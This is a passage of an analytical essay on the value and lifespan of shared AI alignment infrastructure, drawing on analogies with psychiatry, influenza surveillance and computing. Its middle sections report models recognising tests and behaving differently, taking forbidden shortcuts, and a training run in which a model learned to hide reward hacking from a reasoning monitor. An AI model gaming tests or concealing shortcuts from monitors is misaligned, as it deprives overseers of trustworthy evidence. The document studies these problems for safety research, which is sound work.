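Researchers cannot always fill gaps in the record later, because they cannot test a closed model on new benchmarks once its developer has shut it down. They can still link the old model to a new benchmark through models released in between, but each link adds error. If those errors are independent and each is 0.1 on the scale of Ho and colleagues, nine links give a typical error of 0.3, which is more than half a year's progress. Ho and colleagues also left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, so a model that is shut down early may never enter the record.

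Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) lists lost research among the downsides of retiring models. The company says it has to retire them because the cost of serving models rises roughly in proportion to their number. It promises to keep the weights of all its publicly released models, and of later models that its staff use extensively without a public release, for at least as long as the company exists.

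This commitment keeps future research possible but does not give outsiders access. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* describes the first retirement under the new process, in January 2026. Anthropic made an exception and kept Opus 3 available, but has made no similar commitment for future models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models*. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls the promise a small, low-cost step that may end with the company, and suggests arranging for someone else to take over the weights if it does.

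According to *Anthropic models*, a list that covers releases up to about September 2026, Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model. The list already shows Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, as retired. Sixty days is enough time to run current benchmarks on the old model and store its full answers, if somebody has the money and the tests ready. A shared service could do this routinely, but it could not collect answers to questions that nobody had thought of before the model was retired.

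Open weights solve more of the problem, because anyone with a copy of Llama 2 can still give it a test written this year. Open model families also helped Ho and colleagues estimate how fast developers learn to reach a given capability with less computing power. They needed several models of different sizes trained with the same method, and only three families, all open-weight Llama models, had enough data. The central estimate was a sixfold improvement each year, but values for the three families ranged from no improvement to fiftyfold, so even a well-preserved record can leave a lot of uncertainty.

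### Models that keep learning after release

All these tests depend on a model's weights staying fixed between releases. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) considers what would happen under continual learning, in which the weights change while people use the model. A chatbot's memory of earlier conversations, by contrast, is stored as text outside the weights, and the developer can delete it.

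The Initiative describes a hypothetical coding assistant that refuses to write malware when a government institute tests it. After release, users occasionally object to its refusals, some because they do legitimate security work, and the assistant learns that giving in makes users happier. Over thousands of conversations it refuses less and less, although nobody has attacked it or decided to change it. The institute's report then describes a model that is no longer in use.

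The Initiative compares this to a half-life. If the evidence from a test lost half its value every month, about 2 percent would remain after six months, even if the developer never announced a new version. Premise 3 would then apply within a model generation as well as between generations. Test results and maps of a model's internal features would lose the most value, the maps because interpretability researchers have few methods for following a feature while the weights change.

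When the Initiative published the article in January 2026, leading models did not yet use continual learning at scale, and the article predicted that this would take a while. It suggests that developers could limit how far a model may drift before they must retest it, record what the model learns, or keep the parts responsible for safe behavior separate from the parts that learn. None of these methods is mature. Developers could also test continuously, but a model that learns from the tests could learn to pass them without becoming safer.

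Continual learning would nevertheless make shared testing software more valuable. Evaluators would have to repeat their tests every week or even every day, which few could do if each had to build its own system. They would also have to record the date of every score, because the model's name alone would no longer identify what they had tested.

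## Targets that change because they are studied

According to Premise 4, AI systems react to being studied, so researchers make their own infrastructure less accurate by using it. The sciences that study people have long had this problem. In *Kinds of People* (2006), the philosopher Ian Hacking described people as "moving targets" for these sciences. When experts classify people, those people may change, and the experts then have to revise the classification. Hacking named this the looping effect.

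His easiest example is multiple personality. Around 1970 there were a few sensational cases of people who seemed to have more than one personality, a condition doctors had described a century earlier and largely forgotten. Some psychiatrists began to diagnose it, and more and more unhappy people came to them with the symptoms. At first these patients had two or three personalities each, as their doctors expected. Within a decade the average was 17. Psychiatrists added this to the standard description, and therapists tried to draw out still more personalities. Psychiatrists also decided that the cause was early sexual abuse that the patient had forgotten, and patients then began to recall such abuse.

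Clinics, weekend courses for therapists and television talk shows helped spread the description to future patients. Psychiatrists later renamed the condition dissociative identity disorder and stopped expecting patients to have a list of completely separate personalities. According to Hacking, patients then stopped having them. Others dispute his account because they believe such patients had always existed and earlier doctors had missed them.

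Hacking thought that some parts of such a target stay fixed. Autism may have a genetic cause, which would be a fixed target even though nobody has identified it yet. But the group of people with the diagnosis has changed a great deal since the psychiatrist Leo Kanner introduced it in 1943. The first count, in London, found 4.5 autistic children per 10,000. By 2006 some counts found 40, and researchers disagreed about how much of the rise came from wider definitions.

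In his earlier work Hacking had contrasted "interactive kinds", such as psychiatric diagnoses, with the "indifferent kinds" that natural scientists often study. People often know how experts classify them and may change their behavior in response, whereas quarks do not (Reijula, 2021, *Hacking, Ian (1936-)*). *Making Up People and Styles of Scientific Reasoning* (Ortiz Bautista, 2017) discusses two objections. Rachel Cooper and Muhammad Khalidi argued that looping is not unique to people. Dog breeding makes this plausible, because breeders choose which dogs to mate by a written standard, and later dogs fit the standard better without knowing about it. Jonathan Tsou argued that some human kinds are stable. If a mental illness has a strong biological basis, for instance, its main symptoms may stay much the same whatever doctors call it. By 2006 Hacking himself had rejected the idea of a distinct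 class of interactive kinds.

### Drift, intervention and observation

For someone who builds infrastructure, what causes a target to change matters more than whether the target understands what is happening. Some targets change for reasons unrelated to research. American rivers, for example, would have changed just as much if nobody had measured them.

A reacting target changes because people study it or act on it. Bacteria react to an antibiotic, which kills the susceptible ones and leaves the resistant ones to multiply, but they do not react when a laboratory counts them. Drivers react to observation when they slow down for a speed camera and then speed up again.

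The speed camera also shows why a target's reaction to being measured can do more harm than drift. An old flood record may overstate or understate the risk, but newer measurements will gradually correct it. The camera's record of speeds is always too low because drivers slow down near it, and another year of measurements at the same spot will not correct the error.

### Influenza

Influenza viruses change under pressure from human immunity. As people become immune to the common strains, mutants that their antibodies recognize less well spread more easily. Yet the World Health Organization (WHO) has coordinated a global surveillance network since 1952, and health authorities still rely on it to choose the vaccine. The cycle has five steps:

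1. National laboratories in more than 100 countries test samples from patients all year and send some of the viruses to a few specialized centers.
2. The centers read the viruses' genes and check whether antibodies against the current vaccine strain, usually from ferrets, still block the new viruses.
3. Experts meet in February to recommend strains for the northern winter and in September for the southern one.
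4. Manufacturers spend about six months producing the vaccine, mostly by growing the viruses in hens' eggs.
5. During the season, researchers measure how well the vaccine works, and the laboratories collect samples for the next decision.

In the antibody test, laboratories dilute the antibodies until they no longer block the virus. Suppose the antibodies block the vaccine strain up to a 1,280-fold dilution, but a new virus only up to 160-fold. Laboratories usually treat an eightfold difference as a sign that the virus has changed substantially.

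To measure vaccine effectiveness, researchers test patients who see a doctor for a respiratory illness for influenza, and compare the odds of vaccination between those who have it and those who do not. If 100 of 300 patients with influenza had the vaccine, the odds are 100/200, or 0.5. If 150 of 300 patients without influenza had it, the odds are 150/150, or 1. Effectiveness is 1 − 0.5/1, or 50 percent.

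The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) estimated that flu vaccines were between 19 and 60 percent effective in the winters from 2009–10 to 2019–20, with the lowest figure in 2014–15. Laboratories began to notice a changed form of the H3N2 virus in March 2014, a few weeks after the WHO chose the vaccine strains for the northern winter. About four-fifths of the H3N2 viruses that American laboratories examined that season differed from the vaccine strain, and the vaccine gave almost no protection against H3N2. In September the WHO chose a better match for the southern winter of 2015, too late to change the northern vaccine.

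Influenza vaccination is useful even in years when the vaccine works poorly. Suppose that 10 percent of a million people would catch influenza without a vaccine. Giving them all a vaccine that is 40 percent effective would prevent 40,000 cases, and one that is 19 percent effective would still prevent 19,000. For 2019–20, when effectiveness was 39 percent, the CDC estimated that vaccination had prevented roughly 7 million illnesses and 100,000 hospital stays in the United States.

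The arrangement is worthwhile largely because adapting the vaccine costs little compared with developing a new one. Manufacturers replace the strain but keep the factories and most of the process, and regulators don't require a full set of new clinical trials every year. The benefits also arrive in less than a year. When the vaccine fails, vaccinated people fall ill and test positive. The virus cannot evolve to make the vaccine look effective while it keeps infecting people.

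Influenza is a fairly mild test of premise 4, however. Most people in the world do not get a flu vaccine every year, so most of the immunity that drives the virus's evolution comes from infection, and the vaccine may cause little of the change. Surveillance has no effect on the viruses in circulation, although it can alter the samples. Viruses grown in eggs sometimes acquire mutations that help them grow there, which can make the vaccine a worse match for the virus people catch.

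### Models that recognize tests

AI models may react to observation by behaving differently when their input looks like a test. In 2025 Needham and colleagues gave several models 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked how likely each transcript was to be from a test. For a pair with one transcript of each type, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the test transcript the higher likelihood about 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for the human comparison group and 50 percent for guessing.

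This ability has since spread to Chinese models. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, June 2026) reported a research lab's finding that these models had gone from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the level of American ones within a few months. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) identified the lab as Neo Research and listed Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro among the models.

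Knowing that it is being tested does not always change a model's results. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' behavior in OpenAI's safety tests with their behavior in similar situations in real use. The tests were long tasks in which the model came across a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and had to decide how to respond. All six models succeeded less often in the tests than in real use, although one might expect models to behave better when tested.

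The likely reason is that models misjudged what the test was for. For example, a model that meets a warning partway through a task may push on because it assumes the test measures persistence, when the testers wanted to see whether it would stop. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong purpose in their reasoning. Hsu and Arnesen then found that telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference to its score. Telling it the correct purpose raised the score substantially, and telling it a wrong purpose lowered it.

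The blog post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a different result from a small experiment on another developer's models. The task was designed to tempt a model into taking a forbidden shortcut. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34 percent of attempts, but in only 7 percent when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behavior. The same line lowered the rate for the earlier Fable 5.1 only from 57 to 53 percent.

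Fable 5.2 also cheated in only about 10 percent of attempts across the blogger's whole benchmark, compared with about 30 percent for the next best model, Claude Opus 5.5. But it took shortcuts on an ordinary programming task with a flawed scoring system, so its low score may partly reflect how easily it recognized the benchmark's traps. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative and has withdrawn the post's original title, which described the model as paranoid.

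The two results are compatible because they concern different models and kinds of task. They suggest that the effect of awareness can be large, can go in either direction and can change from one model to the next. A correction developed for one model may therefore be wrong for its successor.

Testing a released model does not change its weights, whereas the patients Hacking described came to think of themselves differently. Researchers can therefore measure how a model reacts to being studied by running it twice with one line of the input changed, which psychiatrists could never do with a patient. Any lasting change comes from training, when developers use these measurements to shape the next model.

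### Google's accidental penalty

A mistake at Google showed what can happen when a measurement becomes part of training. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people or other AI models can read this text to look for misconduct. Developers also train models by automatically rewarding good solutions. A model may learn to get the reward through a shortcut, such as writing a program that recognizes the test cases instead of solving the problem. Developers call this reward hacking and often penalize it.

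In one training run, Google accidentally applied such a penalty to the model's written reasoning as well as to its solutions. A model can avoid the penalty by no longer taking shortcuts or by taking them without mentioning them. Both avoid the penalty equally well, and leaving out a few words may be easier to learn than solving a hard problem.

Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, report that openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61 percent during the run, while the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. According to a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the 61 percent is the drop in how often the model's reasoning contained words associated with reward hacking. Over the same period, signs of reward hacking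 in the solutions themselves rose by 26 percent.

If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26 percent, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Shortcuts without any mention roughly quadrupled, from 11 to 46, while those with a mention fell only from 89 to 80. Someone counting suspicious words would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half, although it had grown by about a quarter.

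In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the system that gave out rewards, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model's silence about shortcuts, but weaker evidence that it caused the extra shortcuts, which the model might have learned anyway. The run was small and was not part of any model that Google released. Even so, the result is the closest example here to the arms race that Barez and colleagues feared, though nobody intended it.

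*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) draws on the UK AI Security Institute's tests of new models. It reports that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than the institute expected.

### Measures that can survive a reaction

Premise 4 is therefore right about some uses of infrastructure. If developers train a model on a measure, the measure can become misleading within a single training run. If a model can distinguish a test from real use, the test may be misleading from the start. But the damage depends on how people use the measure, so they can limit the damage, though doing so has drawbacks.

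One approach is to keep tests from the people who train the model. Google's report on its first Gemini models, which HackerNoon republished, describes "strictly held-out" test sets from which the training teams received only general conclusions. The drawback is that engineers learn that a problem exists but don't see the examples that would help them fix it. Outsiders also have to trust results they cannot check.

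A hidden test still becomes less reliable if developers use it too often. Suppose a developer has 20 versions of a model, each with a true pass rate of 80 percent, and tests them all on the same 400 hidden questions. Chance typically moves a score by √(0.8 × 0.2/400), or 2 percentage points. The highest of the 20 scores will on average be about 1.87 times that amount above 80 percent, so the version the developer chooses will seem to pass nearly 84 percent of the time. To score the chosen version accurately, someone has to keep a second hidden test, and write new questions once people have used that one too. Hiding the questions also doesn't stop a model from recognizing the style of a test it has never seen.

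Developers can also keep a measure out of training altogether. Dragan and Popa cite the accident as an example of why Google does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. Under this policy, developers leave bad reasoning uncorrected even when they can see it, which takes some discipline if a commercial release is waiting. The accident also shows that someone has to check what information the reward system can access in every training run, because a policy alone is not enough.

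Using a monitor to reject finished models is much safer than training against it. Suppose one training run in ten produces a deceptive model, and a monitor flags 90 percent of deceptive models and no honest ones. In 1,000 runs, the monitor flags 90 of the 100 deceptive models. If the developer discards those 90, 10 of the remaining 910 models are deceptive, or 1.1 percent instead of 10 percent. Training against the monitor gives no such assurance, because it also favors deception that the monitor misses. But the discarded models may each have been very expensive to train. After a few rejections, the developer will be under strong pressure to adjust a flagged model until it passes, which makes the monitor part of training after all.

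Researchers can also measure what models do in real use, where there is no test to recognize. OpenAI has begun to track the gap that Hsu and Arnesen found, and its *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes a combination of fixed tests, monitoring during training and deployment, and auditors who look for failures. Outside researchers can rarely study real use, because users' conversations are private. Dangerous situations are also rare, and monitors record failures only after they happen. An influenza laboratory also detects infections after they happen, but one more infection does little to change an epidemic, while a single failure by a very capable AI system could do great damage.

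Outside evaluators can get closer to this evidence by working inside the developer. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announces that six Apollo staff will spend four months at OpenAI. They will look for signs that models try to undermine the methods used to align or control them, and examine whether training encourages this and whether it happens when OpenAI's own staff use the models. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the organization's six-week project to check how well OpenAI's internal tests capture behavior such as deception and reward hacking.

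Apollo Research's pilot alone will take two person-years of skilled work at one company, whereas a researcher can repeat an ordinary test on a new model by changing one name in Inspect. The pilot also depends on OpenAI's permission, although the agreement allows the evaluators to publicly disclose the limits they worked under. Much of this work is hard to automate or share between laboratories, so the measures that hold up best when the target reacts to being studied may also benefit least from shared infrastructure.

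## Whether the payoff can come in time

Even infrastructure that keeps its value helps little if its main benefits arrive after developers have built the AI systems that most need aligning (premise 5). The standard example of a slow payoff is the Protein Data Bank, which opened in 1971, 49 years before AlphaFold 2.

Much of that delay came from waiting for large neural networks and fast chips, which DeepMind needed along with the archive to build AlphaFold and which didn't exist for most of that time. A dataset finished today doesn't have to wait for machine learning, so its payoff could come far sooner.

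### How long models and their designs last

The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reports in *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic together released a major model every 73 days in 2023 and every 18 days in 2026. At the 2026 pace, they would release almost 1,000 major models in 49 years.

Many of these releases are cheaper or smaller versions of a recent model, so generations are further apart than releases. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 on May 28, 2026, Opus 5 on July 24 and Opus 5.5 on September 22, about two months apart. OpenAI took 29 months to get from GPT-4 to GPT-5, and 13 more to reach GPT-6 Astra. Which of these steps we count as a generation affects how much value we expect an asset to keep. An asset that keeps 90 percent of its value at each step has 90 percent left after a year with one step, but only 53 percent after a year with six. Smaller steps should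 each reduce the value less, though nobody has measured how much less.

Customers switch models even faster. Cawley (2026) reports in *Teams are moving to new models* that models have a half-life of six weeks in data from Vercel, a company that hosts web applications. If use fell steadily at that rate, about 5 percent would remain after six months. A six-month study would then describe a model that few of these customers still used, even if its findings also applied to the successor.

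The designs behind the models last much longer than the individual models. Developers have built language models on the transformer since 2017 and trained models to reason at length since 2024. A tool that works on any transformer could have been useful for nine years so far, and one that relies on a model's written reasoning for about two. Builders can therefore give themselves more time by choosing what their infrastructure depends on.

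### What two forecasts imply

On November 10, 2026, two groups published very different views of how much time is left. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless someone deliberately and substantially slows AI development. They define this as the point at which an AI company would rather rely only on automated researchers than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also see a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

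Lifland and colleagues' main evidence is METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times their historical rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. Lifland and colleagues infer that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI assistance. Less than three months earlier, the chance of this was below 4 percent even in the most aggressive version of their model. They then extrapolated in several ways from the new estimate and other data, and got dates from February 2027 to mid-2028.

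These dates are uncertain. METR did not run a controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence METR found most informative, as The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) points out. Lifland and colleagues wrote their update in a hurry and warn that it may contain errors. The group's best-known scenario, *AI 2027*, initially predicted progress that was too fast. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measured progress had run at about 65 percent of the pace they had predicted, and later raised this to about 75 percent. The group's forecasts have also been too slow. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for AI that can replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028, after only three months of new evidence.

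Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed of human and organizational change will determine how fast AI transforms society. For instance, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. This continues the view in Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, which compares AI with electricity and the internet.

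The two groups disagree more about how soon changes in models will matter than about how fast models will change. The AI Futures Project's forecast leaves alignment infrastructure roughly a year. Kapoor and colleagues give no date, so the table uses 20 years purely as an illustration. The table shows the value, in years of full benefit, of an asset that is finished now and worthless once the time runs out. The asset keeps 90 percent of its usefulness each year with slow decay and 61 percent with fast decay. The discount rate is 3 percent, as in the earlier payoff formula.

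| Payoff lag | 1 year left, slow decay | 1 year left, fast decay | 20 years left, slow decay | 20 years left, fast decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.45 | 0.34 | 6.4 | 1.4 |
| 2 years | 0 | 0 | 5.2 | 0.65 |
| 10 years | 0 | 0 | 1.4 | 0.009 |

If only a year is left, decay hardly matters, and whether the infrastructure helps in time depends almost entirely on the lag. Construction time matters too. Marblestone and Payne's plan to map five mammal brains would take five years, and only then could anyone start turning the maps into training methods. If the AI Futures Project's forecast is right, that would be far too late unless governments or companies slowed AI development.

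Even the asset with the six-month lag would have trouble paying for itself in a year. The $10 million dataset from the earlier example would need about 1,100 projects a year to break even, nearly seven times the number of outside papers CAIDA counted for 2025. But money saved is a poor measure if the dataset helps developers avoid a disaster in the year when one is most likely.

A funder can also plan for more than one forecast. Suppose she gives the one-year case a 70 percent chance and the 20-year case 30 percent, with slow decay in both. The asset with the six-month lag is then worth 2.2 years of full benefit, the two-year one 1.5 and the ten-year one 0.4. About 86 percent of the value of even the six-month asset comes from the case she thinks less likely, because it would be useful for much longer in that case. She should prefer short lags, but a high chance of an early deadline is no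 reason to reject every asset that takes two years.

A slowdown would improve the odds for all three. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, hopes the industry will slow down. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. If developers stopped building more capable models for a while, researchers would gain time, and the models they had already studied would stay relevant for longer.

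If the AI Futures Project's forecast is even roughly correct, premise 5 is therefore right about infrastructure that takes ten years to produce results. It is a much weaker argument against datasets and testing software that researchers can use within months.

### Wentworth's advice to look for what will last

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argued in early 2022 that people in his field should prepare for the next paradigm change. His example in *Look For Principles Which Will Carry Over To The Next Paradigm* is a theorem that the mathematician Emmy Noether published in 1918. She proved that each symmetry of the laws of physics implies a quantity that never changes. For instance, energy is conserved because the laws stay the same over time. Quantum mechanics replaced classical physics within a few decades, and the principle carried over even though her proof applied only to the older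 theory.

Wentworth had seen something similar in start-ups. The companies he worked for usually had about two years to show results, while most of their code lasted less than one. In hindsight, the most important work was whatever outlasted the code, such as knowledge about the users and sometimes a well-designed software library. He expected the next AI paradigm in less than five years, and thought work that fitted only the current one would probably be thrown away. He pointed to Chris Olah's interpretability team, which had studied image models and then, as far as he could tell, started again from "roughly square zero" on transformers.

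This favors funding general methods and adaptable software over labels for the features of one model. But researchers usually need detailed data about particular cases to find general principles. Johannes Kepler worked out the laws of planetary motion from Tycho Brahe's long record of Mars's positions in the sky. Wentworth recommends looking for principles that hold in both image and text models, which researchers can do only if they have studied some of each in detail. Ognev and colleagues needed data from four models to build a dictionary they could extend to a fifth.

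Olah's team also kept more from its work on image models than Wentworth suggests. Its central ideas, that networks represent concepts as features and connect them in circuits, came from that research and shaped its later work on transformers. The catalogue of what particular image neurons detect was much less useful for studying language models. This fits Wentworth's advice, but it also shows that researchers can get lasting ideas from data that soon lose their value.

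Wentworth's prediction about the next paradigm has turned out partly right. Nearly five years later, developers still build on transformers, but training models to reason at length is a large enough change to count as one of the "major qualitative shifts" he expected. If superhuman AI researchers arrive in 2027, they may well run on designs close to today's, with no new paradigm to prepare for before then. Wentworth accepts that people with short-term goals should often work with what they have, so on this forecast his argument gives much less reason to avoid model-specific data.

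### The argument for waiting

Someone could accept that infrastructure is useful and still say that now is the wrong time to build it, because better tools will soon make it cheaper. Astronomers at the University of Arizona worked out a version of this argument for computers. Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues (1999), in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, assumed that the computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months. They then asked when a researcher with a long calculation should buy a computer. The reasoning has four steps:

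1. A calculation would take N months on a computer bought today.
2. After a wait of s months, a new computer is 2^(s/18) times as fast, so the calculation takes N·2^(−s/18) months.
3. The researcher finishes after s + N·2^(−s/18) months.
4. At the start, each month of waiting shortens the calculation by N·ln(2)/18 months, or about N/26. Waiting therefore helps only if N is more than 26.

A calculation that would take 20 months should start immediately. One that would take 41.2 months should wait a year, because a new computer will then need only 26 months. The researcher finishes after 38 months, about three months earlier than by starting at once, and is free for the first year.

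For AI the threshold could be much lower. Kokotajlo and colleagues estimated in April 2026 that the length of the programming tasks AI can handle was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months. If the speed of building infrastructure doubled every four months, the threshold would fall from 26 months to about six. The builders of a project that now takes two years should then wait eight months before starting, because they would finish 14 months from now instead of 24.

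This exaggerates the case for waiting, because an AI that can handle tasks twice as long does not finish a whole project in half the time. The trend could also end. *Simulations* (2012), which repeats the waiting calculation, warns that Moore's law is only an extrapolation and will eventually fail.

Gottbrath and colleagues also assumed that the researcher gets nothing until the calculation is finished and loses nothing by waiting. Neither is true of infrastructure. The $10 million set of tools, for example, saves its users $4 million a year. If the price of building it halves every 18 months, waiting a year saves $3.7 million but costs the users $4 million, so the builders should start now. If the price halves every four months, waiting a year saves $8.75 million, and they should wait. The case for waiting therefore depends on how much the price would fall compared with what users would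 gain in the meantime.

Early builders can benefit even when their equipment is soon outdated. *Computational Asteroseismology* describes a computer that astronomers assembled to study the interiors of stars. Processor speeds quadrupled soon afterwards, and a much smaller machine could then have done the same work, but the original had made their method feasible. Building early may also help to lower prices. Reading a human genome cost roughly $100 million in 2001 and about $1,000 fifteen years later. The Human Genome Project helped to create the demand and the reference sequence that made the cheaper methods practical, so the $1,000 genome would have taken longer to arrive if every laboratory had waited for it.

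Some data has to be collected now because it will not be available later. For example, researchers cannot get new answers from a closed model after its developer shuts it down. As with the European weather archive, much of the analysis can be done after the data is collected. AI researchers could store models' answers and training records now, and leave most of the labeling to next year's cheaper and better models.

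### Whether AI could rebuild everything on demand

A more extreme form of the argument for waiting is that automated researchers will soon build whatever infrastructure they need. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), summarized by The Rundown AI, gives figures on how close the company's own agents are to this. In October 2026, the agents completed without human help an estimated 46 percent of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the success rate rose from 13 to 35 percent. Some of the improvement may have come from researchers choosing more suitable tasks to delegate.

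*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved checking training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models. OpenAI's researchers also criticized the agents' research judgment. Kapoor and colleagues see a similar divide between tasks whose results are easy to verify and open-ended ones. When they had leading agents conduct open-ended AI research, expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the resulting papers.

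AI can already rebuild some infrastructure easily, including fuzzing harnesses and the labels for a model's features. It is less able to replace data that depend on the outside world. An automated researcher might write a better AlphaFold in an afternoon, but it would still need the protein structures that laboratories spent decades determining. The equivalents in alignment are human judgments about difficult cases, records of how models behaved in real use, and the weights of old models.

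Automated researchers would also need reliable tests. Suppose a project consists of ten tasks in a row, and an agent has a 46 percent chance of succeeding at each. If nobody checks the results along the way, the chance that all ten are right is 0.46¹⁰, or about 1 in 2,400. If a perfect test checks each result and the agent can retry failed tasks, it completes all ten correctly after an average of about 22 task attempts. This assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, which is too optimistic for tasks the agent can't do.

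Now suppose the test wrongly accepts 10 percent of failed attempts. Of every 1,000 attempts, it accepts the 460 good ones and 54 of the 540 bad ones, so about one accepted result in ten is wrong. The chance that all ten tasks are right falls to about one in three. A small flaw in a test therefore does a lot of damage when agents use it repeatedly, and more if they learn to exploit the flaw.

OpenAI's mathematical research illustrates the burden of checking AI-generated results. On October 6, 2026, it released a large collection of results from an internal model. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. Mathematicians can often prevent such errors by having a computer check every step of a formal proof. Alignment researchers have no comparable way to check whether a model is honest.

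Agents could write new alignment tests, but the developers would then be relying on AI to decide whether AI is trustworthy. If the agents had a hidden fault, they might write tests that miss it, either deliberately or because they are unaware of it. Using a different model to write the tests would help only if that model did not have the same fault. Tests that people write and check, and keep out of training, give developers some evidence that does not depend on the agents' honesty. Developers need a stock of these tests before they hand the research over to agents, because afterwards it will be harder to tell whether a new test is sound.

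The stock will not stay useful forever. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities AI needs for research are getting harder to measure, and tests for today's agents may be too easy for next year's. But automation also adds users. Every day, OpenAI's agents already do the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days of work for each researcher. A shared test that human researchers would take years to use 1,100 times could be used that often in weeks if agents ran it in every experiment, although each use would probably save less money.
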